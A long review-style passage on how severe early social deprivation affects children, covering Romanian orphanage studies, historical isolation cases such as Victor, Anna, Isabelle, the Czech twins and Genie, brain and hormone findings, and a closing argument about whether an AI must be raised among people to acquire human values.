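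Adjusting for IQ may hide part of the social deficit, because deprivation itself lowers IQ. Similarly, if a lack of conversation slows both a child's language and the child's grasp of other minds, adjusting for language removes part of the effect of deprivation. However, a comparison without adjustment may exaggerate the deficit. In *A Systematic Review of the Evidence for Impaired Cognitive Theory of Mind*, Benarous, Guilé and colleagues (2015) found that only one of 12 studies of maltreated children had controlled for possible confounders.

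Another weakness of questionnaires about concern for others is that the person filling one in has to know whether the child feels guilty after hurting somebody or cares how a friend feels. A nurse who shares a ward of children with many colleagues may never have seen the child in such a situation, and a new foster parent may have known the child for only a few months. Either may rely on a general impression and rate a quiet or disobedient child as callous.

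Pitula, DePasquale and colleagues, in *Peer Problems Among Postinstitutionalized, Internationally Adopted Children*, compared 78 children adopted from institutions at 17 to 36 months with 45 adopted from foster care and 45 who had not been adopted. When the children were about six, teachers and trained observers reported that those from institutions had more trouble with other children, so parents are not just imagining the difficulty. But a six-year-old may have trouble with other children because he does not care about them, misreads them or cannot wait his turn, and the children from institutions also had more symptoms of inattention and hyperactivity.

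## Children found in isolation

Most of the children in these tests had lived among dozens of people, though none of those people stayed. A few other children grew up with one companion or none, usually because a parent had shut them away. The evidence about them comes from reports by doctors, teachers and psychologists, each describing one child. These reports cover later ages than the group studies did. The Bucharest trial placed all its foster children by 33 months, while some of the isolated children were six, seven or thirteen when they were found.

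### Victor of Aveyron

In January 1800, villagers in southern France caught a boy of about twelve who had been living wild in the woods and did not speak. Jean Itard, a doctor at the Paris institution for deaf-mutes, named him Victor and taught him for about five years, while a housekeeper, Madame Guérin, looked after him. In his reports of 1801 and 1806, Itard wrote that the boy ignored a pistol shot but turned at the crack of a walnut. Victor learned to fetch objects when shown their written names, but he spoke hardly more than a word or two.

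Victor's affections developed much further. He became fond of Madame Guérin. One of his jobs was to lay the table, and after her husband died he set the dead man's place as usual. When he saw that this made her cry, he put the things away and did not set the place again. He apparently connected her distress with what he had done and wanted it to stop.

Itard also tested whether Victor had a sense of justice. He had been punishing the boy's mistakes by shutting him in a dark closet. One day, after Victor had done his work well, Itard scolded him and dragged him towards the closet. Victor fought back and bit Itard's hand. Itard was delighted, because he took the bite as proof that the boy could tell a just punishment from an unjust one. Victor had at least learned when to expect punishment. But he was objecting to his own treatment, which a dog might also do if its owner hit it for obeying,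 so the bite is weak evidence that he thought a rule applied to everyone.

Nobody knows how long Victor had lived alone. He can hardly have survived in the woods as an infant, so someone must have looked after him for his first few years. The reference publisher EBSCO reports modern speculation that his family abandoned him and that he may have been autistic.

### Anna and Isabelle

The American sociologist Kingsley Davis described two girls, born a month apart, who were discovered within nine months of each other in 1938. *Final Note on a Case of Extreme Isolation* (Davis, 1947) reports that the grandfather of one girl, Anna, refused to have her in his house because her mother was unmarried. Anna moved eight times in her first five and a half months, including stays in two children's homes and at the house of a minister who considered adopting her. Her mother finally took her back and kept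 her upstairs in an attic-like room. The mother worked on the farm all day, fed Anna almost nothing but cow's milk and gave her barely enough care to keep her alive.

When Anna left that room, at nearly six, she could not walk, talk or feed herself. Her legs were skeletal, and she was so apathetic that it was hard to tell whether she could hear. At eight she still did not speak, and a psychologist put her mental age at 19 months. By the time she died of jaundice at ten and a half, she was talking in phrases and had a mental age of about two and a half.

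Her conduct had improved more than these scores suggest. According to the last report from her school for children with intellectual disabilities, she washed her hands and brushed her teeth from habit, loved a doll and tried to help other children. The report does not describe the help, so she may have been copying the staff. Still, she did these things after more than five years without friendly attention.

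Isabelle spent most of her first six and a half years in a dark room with her mother, who had been deaf and without speech since the age of two. They communicated by gesture. Rickets had bent Isabelle's legs so far that the soles of her shoes nearly met when she stood. She made only a croaking sound and was afraid of strangers, especially men. Her first intelligence test, like Anna's at eight, gave a mental age of 19 months.

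Specialists thought nobody could teach Isabelle to speak, but Marie Mason, a speech specialist at Ohio State University, and others began training her intensively, at first through mime. Isabelle attempted her first sound after a week. Just over two months later she was making sentences, and nine months after that she could read words, write well and add up to ten. By the age of fourteen she had passed the sixth grade, and her teachers said she took part in school like any other child.

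Davis writes that her IQ trebled in a year and a half and that her development was normal by eight and a half. Psychologists then calculated IQ by dividing mental age by actual age and multiplying by 100. For Isabelle's first test, at about 78 months old, this gives

19 / 78 × 100 ≈ 24

Tripling an IQ of about 24 gives about 73, which is still well below average. If Davis instead started from her score on a scale of social maturity, which matched that of a child of two and a half, her IQ would have risen from about 38 to 115. He does not say which figure he used. Her progress was remarkable either way, but "normal" may overstate it, since most of her sixth-grade classmates were younger than she was.

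In 1940, when he knew only about Anna, Davis thought it almost impossible for any child to become normal after long early isolation. Isabelle's case changed his mind, and he concluded in 1947 that isolation up to the age of six need not cause permanent harm. That conclusion is too strong if isolation means having no responsive company, because Isabelle was with her mother nearly all the time, and her mother presumably answered her gestures. Isabelle was deprived of speech, daylight and contact with anyone else, so her recovery is good evidence that a child can learn to talk late, but poor evidence about a child like Anna, who had nobody.

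### The Czech twins

In *Severe Deprivation in Twins*, the Czech psychologist Jarmila Koluchova (1972) describes identical twin boys, born in September 1960, whose mother died soon after their birth. They spent their first eleven months in a children's home, which recorded their development as normal. At about eighteen months they went to live with their father and his new wife. For the next five and a half years, the stepmother kept them in an unheated closet or locked them in the cellar, and forbade the other four children to talk to them. They slept on a plastic sheet on the floor and had a few building bricks to play with. Both adults beat them.

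The authorities removed the boys in December 1967, when they were seven. They could barely walk, and they talked to each other mostly in gestures. Mechanical toys, television and traffic terrified them. They could not understand that pictures represented objects, and the psychologists had to start with pictures that matched real objects in size and colour. Their mental age was about three. They approached adults positively but indiscriminately, as many children from institutions do.

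The twins then lived in a children's home for about a year and a half. In July 1969, when they were almost nine, they went to live with two unmarried sisters, one of whom became their foster mother. They formed deep ties to this family, and when Koluchova first visited, she had to reassure them that she had not come to take them away. When they had learned enough language to describe their old home, they called their stepmother "that unkind lady", and their account matched the evidence from her trial.

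Koluchova tested the boys every year with the same intelligence scale.

| Age | Twin P: full IQ | Twin J: full IQ |
|---|---|---|
| 8 years 4 months | 80 | 72 |
| 9 years | 82 | 73 |
| 10 years | 91 | 89 |
| 11 years | 95 | 93 |

Practice is unlikely to explain the twins' gains of 15 and 21 points, because children do only a little better on a test they have taken before. According to *Koluchova's twins* (1976), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, the twins reached an IQ of 100 at fourteen and were popular, though still anxious about their past. Koluchova followed them for more than twenty years. By thirty they had married, had skilled jobs and many friends, and were still close to their foster family.

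### Genie

In 1970, social workers in California found a thirteen-year-old girl whom researchers called Genie. Since she was about twenty months old, her father had kept her alone in a bedroom, tied to a child's toilet seat by day and confined in a covered cot at night. He beat her when she made a noise, and she had learned to suppress almost every sound except a whimper.

The linguist Susan Curtiss worked with Genie for several years and published the main account in 1977. Genie learned many words and combined them to say what she wanted, but she continued to use few word endings or linking words. She became attached to several of the adults around her. For about four years she lived with the family of a psychologist on the research team. After 1975 she passed through a series of foster homes, some abusive, and largely stopped speaking.

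Genie is the usual example for the claim that grammar has to be learned before puberty. Curtiss wrote in articles after her 1977 book that Genie had never mastered English grammar. But in 1995 the linguist Peter Jones found examples in that book of Genie still acquiring word endings and sentence forms at eighteen. If he is right, Genie was still learning grammar when her care was disrupted, and nobody knows how much more she would have learned.

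### What separates good recovery from poor

The table sets the cases side by side.

| Child | Age when found | Start of isolation | Company during isolation | Care afterwards | Speech | Affection and conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victor | about 12 | unknown | none known | one teacher and one housekeeper for years | a word or two | fond of his housekeeper, tried not to upset her |
| Anna | nearly 6 | 5½ months | mother, for feeding | county home, then a school for retarded children | phrases at 10 | tried to help other children |
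| Isabelle | 6½ | birth or soon after | mother, nearly all the time | intensive speech training | good | cheerful, joined in at school |
| The twins | 7 | 18 months | each other | children's home, then a stable foster family | normal | close to their foster family |
| Genie | 13 | about 20 months | almost none | one family for four years, then several foster homes | many words, little grammar, later near silence | attached to several adults |

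In *Extreme deprivation in early childhood* (1984), the British psychiatrist David Skuse reviewed five published cases and one new one to find what they had in common. He asked what minimum experience a child needs for normal development, whether there are critical periods, and what is the least help that can later undo the harm. The cases provide more evidence on some of these questions than on others.

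The children who did best had each had a companion who responded to them. Koluchova assumed the twins had borne their treatment better than a single child could have. The *British Medical Journal* editorial raises another possibility, that eighteen months of reasonable care before the isolation protected them. Among British adoptees from Romania, too, lasting trouble was concentrated in children whose deprivation had lasted beyond the first six months. But Genie was also about twenty months old when she was shut away, so a tolerable start is not enough by itself for a good recovery. Isabelle's recovery suggests that it is not always necessary either, provided somebody shares the isolation.

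The effects of companionship are hard to separate from those of later care, because the children who had a companion also got the best teaching or the best home. Anna was about as old as Isabelle when rescued and had nearly the same test score, but she never had skilled speech training. Davis thought this might account for much of the difference between them. Only Victor had devoted care but, as far as anyone knows, no earlier companion. He learned very little speech, which would suggest that companionship matters more than later care, unless he was autistic.

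Age at rescue matters less than the orphanage studies would suggest. Anna, the youngest when found, had one of the poorest recoveries, while the twins, found at seven, recovered well. Victor and Genie, who were found latest, did badly at language, which fits a sensitive period for speech. They also had the least company, so their poor language could be due to late rescue, isolation or both.

Affection follows a different pattern. Victor never learned to talk and Genie learned to talk only in fragments, yet both became attached to the people who looked after them, Genie in her teens. The twins formed a lasting tie to a foster mother whom they met at almost nine, far older than any child the Bucharest researchers placed. The wish for a particular person's company seems to survive very long deprivation. Skills fare worst, above all language. The Romanian adoptees with quasi-autism likewise wanted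 company but could not easily keep a conversation going.

### Six children who had only each other

Isabelle's mother may have protected her, and the twins' tie to each other may have protected them. The best evidence on how much protection another child can provide comes from a 1951 paper by Anna Freud, a psychoanalyst, and Sophie Dann, a nurse, which described six Jewish orphans. TCJ's *'An Experiment in Group Upbringing' by Anna Freud and Sophie Dann* summarises the paper. The Nazis had deported and killed the children's parents. The children reached the Theresienstadt camp at between six and twelve months old and lived there for two to three years in a ward for motherless children, where inmates looked after them but had no time to play with them. Soviet troops freed them in the spring of 1945. That October, aged about three or four, they moved together to a house in Sussex, where Dann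 and her sister cared for them for a year.

*Bulldogs Bank*, an account by the 45 Aid Society, a charity for child survivors, describes children who destroyed all the toys and bit, hit and spat at the adults. But they became upset if separated from each other even for a moment, and refused to be parted for a treat. They carried each other's coats on outings and watched over one another's safety. If one did not want to go for a walk, the others stayed at home.

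The Sussex children were attached to one another by the ordinary test, since they protested at separation and wanted particular children rather than anyone who was kind. Infant monkeys reared only with others of their own age also became attached to each other, but they were clumsy and frightened and could hardly match the practical care the children gave one another.

They also insisted that everyone get the same, and even refused different treatments for different illnesses. From November 1945 they insisted that the staff take turns and share as well. Children who demand equal shares may only want to avoid losing out, but these children were also applying the rule to adults. TCJ remarks that such a sense of fairness normally comes only after a secure attachment to an adult, yet these children seem to have had it before most of them had formed one.

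It is less clear where they got the rule. They may have worked it out among themselves, since children who depend on each other and have almost nothing have good reason to share equally. They may also have copied it from adults who handed out the ward's food in equal portions. They did not treat each other quite as equally as the charity's account suggests. TCJ mentions some discrimination against a girl the paper calls Leah.

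The children were at first considerate only toward one another. By early 1946 they were helping the staff and asking where absent members were, and by the spring they were identifying with the staff, but the adults never became as important to any of them as the other five children. Only Ruth, who had been close to a woman on the ward in Theresienstadt, formed something like a daughter's tie to one of the Dann sisters, and she was also the one who became envious and competitive. Freud and Dann thought this was because siblings ordinarily compete for a parent, so children without a parent have nothing to compete for. Their explanation rests on one child, and Freud was a psychoanalyst who expected rivalry over parents.

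The six children had also had some care from adults. Inmates on the ward had fed and cleaned them, and they had spent several months in good care between leaving the camp and arriving in Sussex. Freud and Dann had no comparison group, and the observers were the staff who looked after the children and were bitten by them. In a comment under the TCJ summary, a reader who claims to have been one of the children wrote that the summary contains many mistakes but did not say which.

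With these reservations, the case is good evidence that children can give each other someone to be attached to and a reason to be considerate. The children lagged in skills that adults usually teach. They arrived unable to play with toys and only pushed furniture about, but they caught up quickly once somebody showed them how. Freud and Dann judged them restless, aggressive and hard to handle, but "neither deficient, delinquent, nor psychotic". The psychologist Sarah Moskovitz later interviewed 24 of the youngest child survivors who had come to Britain, including some of the six. According to the 45 Aid Society's *Sarah Moskovitz, Love despite Hate*, she found them resilient as adults. She could interview only people who agreed to talk, and those who were doing badly may have been less willing.

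### Wolf children

Stories of children raised by animals seem to offer the purest test, since such children would have had company, but not human company. In the best-known story, Joseph Singh, a missionary in Midnapore, India, said he had taken two girls, Kamala and Amala, from a wolves' den in 1920. He wrote that they moved on all fours, ate raw meat and howled at night. Amala died within a year, and Kamala died in 1929.

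Almost all the evidence for the story comes from Singh, who ran the orphanage where the girls lived and needed donations for it. His diary was not published until the early 1940s. Davis wrote a foreword to the published diary and cited it in his paper on Anna, so serious scholars believed Singh at the time. Researchers who investigated in the 1950s could not find a reliable witness to the capture. The French surgeon Serge Aroles, who searched the archives, concluded in 2007 that Singh had invented the wolves and written the diary after both girls were dead.

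Even an honest report of a feral child would be weak evidence about the effects of isolation. The psychologist Bruno Bettelheim argued in 1959 that so-called feral children were autistic or disturbed children whose parents had recently abandoned them. A child who crawls and does not speak looks the same whether the cause is isolation or an earlier condition, and nobody saw the child beforehand.

### Reasoning from single cases

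The same gap weakens the better cases. Nobody tested Anna as a baby, and her mother had an IQ of 50. Genie's father already believed she was intellectually disabled when he locked her up. Families may be more willing to hide a disabled child than a healthy one, in which case the disability would be partly a cause of the isolation rather than a result of it.

Recovery and failure are unequal as evidence on this point. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a third of hidden children have a serious disability from birth. Suppose also that a disabled child makes slow progress after rescue 95 per cent of the time, and a healthy one 30 per cent of the time, because the later care is often poor. Then the chance that a child who progresses slowly was disabled from birth is

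(⅓ × 0.95) / (⅓ × 0.95 + ⅔ × 0.30) ≈ 0.61

For a child who progresses fast, it is

(⅓ × 0.05) / (⅓ × 0.05 + ⅔ × 0.70) ≈ 0.03

Isabelle was almost certainly a healthy baby, but Anna's slow progress makes it unclear whether she was too. Outcomes also differed widely among the three siblings in Skuse's study, so something other than their shared home must have mattered.

The twins and Genie suffered severe violence as well as isolation, but Isabelle does not seem to have been beaten, and Anna's mother mainly ignored her. Genie's near silence in the first months may have come as much from fear of her father as from a lack of practice at speaking, but the twins recovered despite both the violence and the isolation.

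Most of the observers also wanted to prove something. Itard believed that society makes people human, and he wanted his methods to work. Koluchova was an expert witness at the stepmother's trial, where she had to refute the claim that the boys had been defective from birth. She may have been right, but she may also have looked harder for signs of recovery than for lasting damage. The researchers who studied Genie were interested mainly in grammar and recorded her sentences far more carefully than her friendships.

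The twins' well-documented recovery shows that a child deprived of adult affection from eighteen months to seven years can still come to love someone. Anna's and Genie's poor outcomes do not show that recovery is impossible, because either child might have done much better with other teachers or a different condition at birth. Nor can these cases show how many children recover. The twins count as one case for this purpose, since they shared their genes, their cellar and their foster mother, and journals are more likely to publish spectacular recoveries or failures than ordinary outcomes.

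## What changes in the brain and in reward

The Czech twins came to love a foster mother whom they met at almost nine. Many Romanian adoptees left their institutions years younger than that, yet in their mid-twenties they were still too familiar with strangers. Researchers have at least four accounts of what a lack of company does to a child that might explain why one motive recovers and another does not. The evidence for them comes from learning tasks, brain scans and hormones.

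### Four accounts

According to the reward account, infants enjoy things such as milk, warmth and touch from birth, and a person who reliably brings these becomes rewarding too. On a ward where a different nurse comes each time, the child can't link these rewards to any one person and so has little reason to want anyone. Harlow's monkeys ran to a cloth mother that had never fed them, so comfort is probably a more important reward here than food.

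On the signal account, the child may want company but never learns to read social signals. A smile or a change of tone means little to someone who has not seen what usually follows it.

According to the sensitive-period account, the brain can make full use of certain experiences only for a limited time. According to the general-damage account, stress and monotony harm the whole growing brain, impairing social motives along with everything else.

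| Account | What should be weak | What a good family should achieve later |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Wanting particular people | Recovery at any age |
| Signals | Reading faces, telling familiar people from strangers | Gradual recovery with practice |
| Sensitive period | Whatever the brain was ready to develop at the time | Much before the period closes, little afterwards |
| General damage | IQ, attention, learning of every kind, brain growth | Partial recovery, less after longer deprivation |

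These accounts can be true together. Stress might close a sensitive period early, for example, and a child who finds people unrewarding will get less practice at reading them.

### Experience the species can count on

In 1987 the psychologist William Greenough and his colleagues James Black and Christopher Wallace distinguished two ways in which experience shapes the brain. They called the first "experience-expectant". Nearly every kitten sees light and edges once its eyes open, so the visual system could evolve to depend on that experience for part of its wiring. The young brain grows more connections between nerve cells than it needs, and seeing determines which of them survive. If an experimenter keeps one eye shut during the early weeks, that eye loses most of its connections, and opening it later does not restore normal sight.

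The second kind, "experience-dependent", covers whatever an individual animal happens to meet, such as where food lies in its territory. The brain cannot prepare connections for these experiences in advance, so it forms new ones as the animal learns, at any age. Even adult rats grow more connections after moving from bare cages to cages full of objects and companions.

Katie McLaughlin, Margaret Sheridan and Charles Nelson applied this distinction to neglect in 2017. Human infants without a caregiver died, so the infant brain evolved to use the care that surviving infants could count on. A ward without steady caregivers does not provide that care. Who the caregiver is and what she is like differ from child to child.

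The distinction overlaps with the one between triggering and instructive causes, but this one is about how reliably an experience occurs and when the brain can use it.

The idea that the brain "expects" an experience is testable only if it includes a prediction about timing, because any experience can be called "expected" once its absence has done harm. Attachment does not follow the same timing as the kitten's vision. Children in Bucharest became securely attached to foster parents they met at about two, and the twins did so much later. If the brain expects a caregiver, attachment can apparently still form after a long delay.

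Wariness of strangers may be a better candidate. It normally emerges between six and twelve months and increases little in the following year. Kay and colleagues suggest that in some deprived children it never develops, perhaps because they have no familiar person to contrast with a stranger. This would explain why overfriendliness can persist in a child who is securely attached to adoptive parents.

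### Trying harder for a reward

*Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* describes how the Bucharest researchers tested learning when the children were about 12. In one computer game, cartoon animals swung into view with 0, 1, 2 or 4 stars on their bellies. A child who pressed a key at the right moment broke the animal open and won its stars, which counted towards a $10 prize. The game based each child's time limit on their speed in a practice round. Children who respond to reward should hit more of the four-star animals than those with no stars.

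The care-as-usual children raised their accuracy for the four-star animals less than the foster children did. The published test statistic implies a gap of about 0.57 standard deviations:

√(7.25 × (1/48 + 1/42)) ≈ 0.57

The foster children did not differ detectably from those who had never lived in an institution.

In the second task, the numbers 1 to 4 appeared on a screen and the child pressed the matching button. Some blocks secretly repeated a ten-number sequence, so a child who learned it would become more accurate in those blocks than in random ones. The care-as-usual group learned the sequence less well than the foster group, by about 0.75 standard deviations, and the foster group did not fully catch up with the never-institutionalised group.

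The researchers assigned children to foster care at random, so this is good evidence that an early move to a family improves both kinds of learning. On the reward account, this may be because caregivers supply most of an infant's rewards and respond to what the infant does. A baby whose crying brings someone learns that its behaviour has predictable results, and on the wards crying brought someone much less often.

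But the hidden sequence had little to do with motivation, although a smiling face did follow each correct press, so a deficit there suggests a wider problem with learning associations. Children's responses to the prizes are also a poor guide to their social motives. A girl who makes no extra effort for four stars may still badly want her mother, and many overfriendly children seek out company more than other children do.

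Children who responded less to reward had more symptoms of depression, according to both teachers and caregivers, but they did not get on worse with other children. Poor sequence learning predicted trouble with other children. The researchers concluded that weaker learning is one way institutional care leads to later depression and peer problems.

That conclusion is less secure than the effect on learning, because foster care improved neither outcome. On a scale from 0 to 2, teachers rated depression at 0.47 in the care-as-usual group and 0.40 in the foster group, a difference that chance could easily explain, compared with 0.14 in the never-institutionalised group. The two randomised groups had almost identical peer ratings. Foster care could still reduce depression slightly through its effect on reward learning while other influences hide the benefit, but the estimated effect through that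 path was only a few hundredths of a point. The researchers also measured learning and mood at the same age, so low mood may have made children less interested in earning stars, rather than poor reward learning lowering their mood.

### Fourteen studies against fourteen

The Bucharest result comes from one sample. Ruge, Ehlers and colleagues (2024), in *How adverse childhood experiences get under the skin*, reviewed 43 studies of reward learning after many kinds of childhood adversity, from sexual abuse to poverty. Of the 28 that measured behaviour, 14 found weaker reward learning or response to reward, and 14 found no significant difference.

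That is far more than chance would produce. If adversity made no difference, about 1 study in 40 should find a significant weakening, which is fewer than one of the 28. Studies with several outcome measures have several chances to find one, and journals prefer positive results, but it would take a great many unpublished null results to explain 14 positive ones.

Ruge and colleagues call the weakening a consistent pattern, but 14 out of 28 is an even split. A modest effect present in every population would also produce roughly this split. A study with 30 people in each group detects a true difference of half a standard deviation slightly less than half the time, and about a third of the studies that the reviewers rated had smaller groups. The same split could arise if adversity had a large effect in some populations and none in others.

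Weak reward learning seems to follow threat as well as deprivation. Four of the seven behavioural studies that looked only at deprivation found it, and so did four of the five that looked only at threat. In 9 of 21 studies, people with a history of adversity also responded less to a cue that predicted something unpleasant, while 3 studies found a stronger response. These results fit general damage better than the idea that missing caregivers disrupt reward in particular. They also fit adaptation, since a child in an unpredictable home may benefit from not relying on any cue.

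Brain scan results are even less consistent. Ten of 17 studies found less activity while people waited for a reward, but six or seven found more. The reward studies used money, points and similar prizes, so they hardly test whether company itself is rewarding. The report on the Bucharest tasks cites a more direct study, in which the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that responds to rewards, responded less to pleasant social pictures in young people from institutions than in others.

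### Mothers and strangers

Olsavsky, Telzer and colleagues (2013), in *Indiscriminate amygdala response to mothers and strangers after early maternal deprivation*, scanned the brains of 67 young people aged 4 to 17 while they looked at photographs of their mother and of an unfamiliar woman. The researchers focused on the amygdala, a small structure that helps pick out what is emotionally important. Thirty-three had lived in institutions for between five months and about five and a half years before adoption.

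According to PsyPost's *Kids whose bond with mother was disrupted early in life show changes* (2013), the amygdala in typically raised children responded much more to their mother than to a stranger. In adopted children the two responses were similar, and the response to strangers was stronger than in typically raised children. Parents reported more indiscriminate friendliness in adopted children whose amygdala responses to mother and stranger differed less.

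Children with this pattern may still have recognized and loved their mothers. Olsavsky thought the pattern could persist even in children who had formed attachments to their adoptive parents. It may also be a sensible adjustment to a ward where any passing adult might be the next source of care. But a strong amygdala response can accompany either interest or alarm. The researchers also scanned each child only once, so they could not tell whether the brain response led children to approach strangers or years of approaching strangers changed the brain response.

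The weaker distinction extends beyond mothers. *Discrimination of amygdala response predicts future separation anxiety in youth* reports on 74 young people who saw trustworthy and untrustworthy faces. The amygdala distinguished less clearly between these faces in those who had lived in institutions, especially those adopted at older ages. This gives some support to the signal account, since telling trustworthy from untrustworthy faces presumably takes experience of many people's faces and how those people behaved.

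### Oxytocin and vasopressin

A much-cited hormone study appeared to show that a mother's touch affects deprived children differently from other children. In *Early experience in humans is associated with changes in neuropeptides*, Wismer Fries, Ziegler and colleagues (2005) studied oxytocin and vasopressin, two hormones that help many mammals form bonds. *Psychologists glimpse biological imprint of childhood neglect* (Basu, 2005) describes the procedure. Eighteen four-year-olds from Russian and Romanian orphanages, who were living with adoptive families in the Milwaukee area, gave urine samples. Each child then sat on the lap of their adoptive mother or an unfamiliar woman for a 30-minute computer game, with prompts to whisper to each other, tickle each other and pat each other on the head. Afterwards the children gave another sample.

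Children living with their biological parents had higher oxytocin after playing with their mothers, but the adopted children did not. The adopted children also had lower baseline vasopressin. If contact with a mother normally triggers a hormonal response that makes her rewarding, the absence of that response would be direct evidence for the reward account.

There are several reasons to doubt this finding. The study compared 18 adopted children with 21 others, and with groups that small it could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.9 standard deviations. The British Psychological Society pointed out that the comparison children had played with their biological mothers and the others with adoptive mothers. Wismer Fries replied that this was the point, because the new mothers were not activating the hormonal system as mothers usually do. But children adopted at birth might respond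 in the same way, and the study would have needed a group of them to show whether the orphanage mattered.

The measurements are a more serious worry. In 2006 George Anderson published a letter titled *Report of Altered Urinary Oxytocin and AVP Excretion in Neglected Orphans Should Be Reconsidered*. A published critique of laboratory errors estimated that the reported concentrations were wrong by about a million-fold and attributed the mistake to unsuitable methods. An error in units alone would not affect the comparison between the groups, but if the test was picking up other substances, the comparison is weak evidence about either hormone.

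Even accurate urine measurements would not establish what happened in the brain. *Discussions and perspectives regarding oxytocin as a biomarker in human investigations* finds contradictory evidence on whether oxytocin levels in the body follow those in the fluid around the brain. The two tend to rise together under stress but tend not to match at rest. However, *Early Social Environment Affects the Endogenous Oxytocin System* cites a study of children in which blood levels did predict levels in that fluid.

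The link between touch and oxytocin is also less dependable than the 2005 study assumed. *Oxytocin but not naturally occurring variation in caregiver touch associates with infant* found that neither caregivers' reports of touch nor researchers' observations of it predicted infants' oxytocin. In another experiment with a touching game, mothers had more oxytocin after playing with an unfamiliar child than after playing with their own. The 2005 hormone study is weak support for any of the four accounts.

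### Smaller brains and blunted stress reactions

Mackes, Golm and colleagues (2020), in *Early childhood deprivation is associated with alterations in adult brain structure*, scanned the brains of 67 of the Romanian adoptees and 21 of the British ones in their twenties. The Romanian group's brains were on average 8.57 per cent smaller than the British group's, a difference of 1.13 standard deviations. Within the Romanian group, each extra month of deprivation was associated with a brain volume 3 cubic centimetres, or 0.27 per cent, smaller.

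At that monthly rate, it would take about 32 months to produce the whole gap:

8.57 / 0.27 ≈ 32

Most of the adoptees had probably left before then. Either the first few months did more harm than later ones, or something besides time in the institution caused part of the difference. Mackes and colleagues considered national differences in head size but thought they were far too small to explain the difference.

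Differences in height, birth weight and genes linked to brain size did not explain the relation between brain size and time in the institution. Hunger is harder to rule out, because low weight on arrival predicted a smaller brain and the researchers did not know what the children had eaten. The standardised coefficient for weight was 0.19, which just missed statistical significance.

Brain volume statistically accounted for about half of the 11-point IQ gap between the groups and about a third of the gap in ADHD symptoms, but it did not account for autism symptoms. People born extremely early also have smaller brains and lower IQs, so two different hardships seem to have similar effects, as the general-damage account predicts. It is much less clear that a smaller brain explains anything about wanting company.

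After adjusting for total brain size, Mackes and colleagues found no difference in the volume of the amygdala or the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, so the regional results do not point to damage in the centres of emotion or reward. Volume is a crude measure, however. An area of the right temporal lobe was relatively large in the deprived group, and those in whom it was larger had fewer ADHD symptoms, so some changes may compensate for harm. *A Prospective Study of the Impact of Severe Childhood Deprivation* found that adults deprived as small children had smaller tracts of white matter, the fibres that connect brain regions, but no difference in its fine organisation.

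*Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* reports that, in Bucharest, children who had spent a long time in institutions had unusually weak hormonal and nervous reactions to laboratory stress before adolescence, while foster children's reactions were close to normal. In the care-as-usual group, children who had been through more stressful events outside their control by age 12 had more behaviour problems at 16. Each event added about 0.32 points on a standardised score, compared with 0.05 in the foster group. The difference between these effects is 0.27, with a standard error of about 0.14 calculated from the published intervals, so the protective effect of foster care is only just distinguishable from chance.

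Stress might also speed up development and so shorten a sensitive period. Gee, Gabard-Durnam and Flannery (2013), in *Early developmental emergence of human amygdala-prefrontal connectivity after maternal deprivation*, found that in children from institutions the amygdala and the front of the brain already worked together in a way more typical of adolescents. The stress hormone cortisol statistically accounted for this. Nim Tottenham, the senior researcher on the study of mothers and strangers, says in BOLD's *Early institutional care and the developing brain* that extreme neglect seems to shorten the period of plasticity. If she is right, good care would have to come early partly because deprivation itself makes the sensitive period end sooner.

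### When timing matters

Studies disagree about when the harm sets in.

| Outcome | Children | Result for timing |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting symptoms up to the mid-twenties | Romanian adoptees in Britain | Rare after less than 6 months in an institution, then a jump |
| Adult brain volume | Romanian adoptees (Mackes and colleagues) | Steady loss between 3 and 41 months |
| Trust in peers at about 13 | Adoptees in the United States | Lower after adoption past the first birthday |
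| Secure attachment at 42 months | Bucharest foster children | More common after placement before 24 months |
| Reactions to stress before adolescence | Bucharest foster children | Closest to normal after placement before 24 months |
| Extra effort for reward at 12 | Bucharest children | Less with a larger share of life in institutions |
| Behaviour problems at 16 | Bucharest foster children | No relation to age at placement |
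| Amygdala response to mother and stranger | Adoptees (Olsavsky and colleagues) | Less distinct with later adoption |

The cut-offs at 6, 12 and 24 months look like estimates of when sensitive periods close, but they depend heavily on which children each study had. The Bucharest trial placed no child before six months, so it could not have found a step there. Its foster children moved at 23.4 months on average, with a standard deviation of 6.7, which means that a split at 24 months cuts the group roughly in half. Those placed earlier and later then differ by about

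2 × 0.8 × 6.7 ≈ 11 months

in average age at placement. A steady decline with no threshold at all would also produce a difference between the two halves.

Ruge and colleagues found no sign that the timing of adversity affected reward learning, since the balance between results showing weaker learning and results showing no change was about the same in children as in adults. This is a weak test of timing, because the comparison reflects people's age when they were tested more than their age when the adversity happened.

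Even a perfect curve would be hard to interpret. Suppose that each month of deprivation changes some outcome by *a*, each month of age at the move to a family changes it by *b*, and each month in the new family changes it by *c*. For a child who entered the institution at birth, spent *D* months there and took the test at age *T*, the age at the move is also *D*, and the time in the family is *T* − *D*. The total effect is

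*aD* + *bD* + *c*(*T* − *D*) = *cT* + (*a* + *b* − *c*)*D*

If everyone takes the test at the same age, the data show only the combined effect of longer deprivation, joining the family at an older age, and fewer months of good care. Any of these, or any mixture of them, could account for the loss of 0.27 per cent of brain volume per month.

Testing people at several ages helps isolate *c*, provided a comparison group shows how the outcome changes with age alone. It cannot separate *a* from *b*. Separating them would require children who entered institutions at different ages, but children who enter later have usually lost a parent or left a violent home, so they would differ from the others in more than timing.

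## Would an AI have to be raised among people?

Researchers cannot say exactly which months of company a child needs, but a child who gets almost none grows up different from other children in ways that food and shelter do not prevent. Some people who think about AI have drawn a conclusion from this. If human beings have to grow up among people in order to care about them, the reasoning goes, a machine will have to do so too. In steps, the argument is:

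1. Human values need input from other people in order to form.
2. That input works through interaction, in which people respond to the child and the child responds to them.
3. An AI would need the same kind of input to acquire human-like values.
4. So the training of an AI with human-like values has to include interaction with people.

The conclusion follows if the three premises are true. *Develop anthropomorphic AGI to save humanity from itself* comes close to this conclusion. It proposes modeling artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do most of what people can) entirely on the human mind, then rearing it much like a child in a caring, supportive environment. Most writers on the subject accept only part of the argument, and they disagree about which part.

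### Do human values need other people?

Children clearly need other people to develop attachment, as the Bucharest trial established, and those raised without company are also worse at keeping up a conversation. The evidence that concern for others depends on company is weaker, because most of the long-deprived Romanian adoptees scored no higher for callousness than other adults. Hardly anyone has tested whether deprived children treat a rule as binding on everyone. The claim that values need social input is therefore well supported for attachment to a particular person, but not much more than a guess for fairness or honesty.

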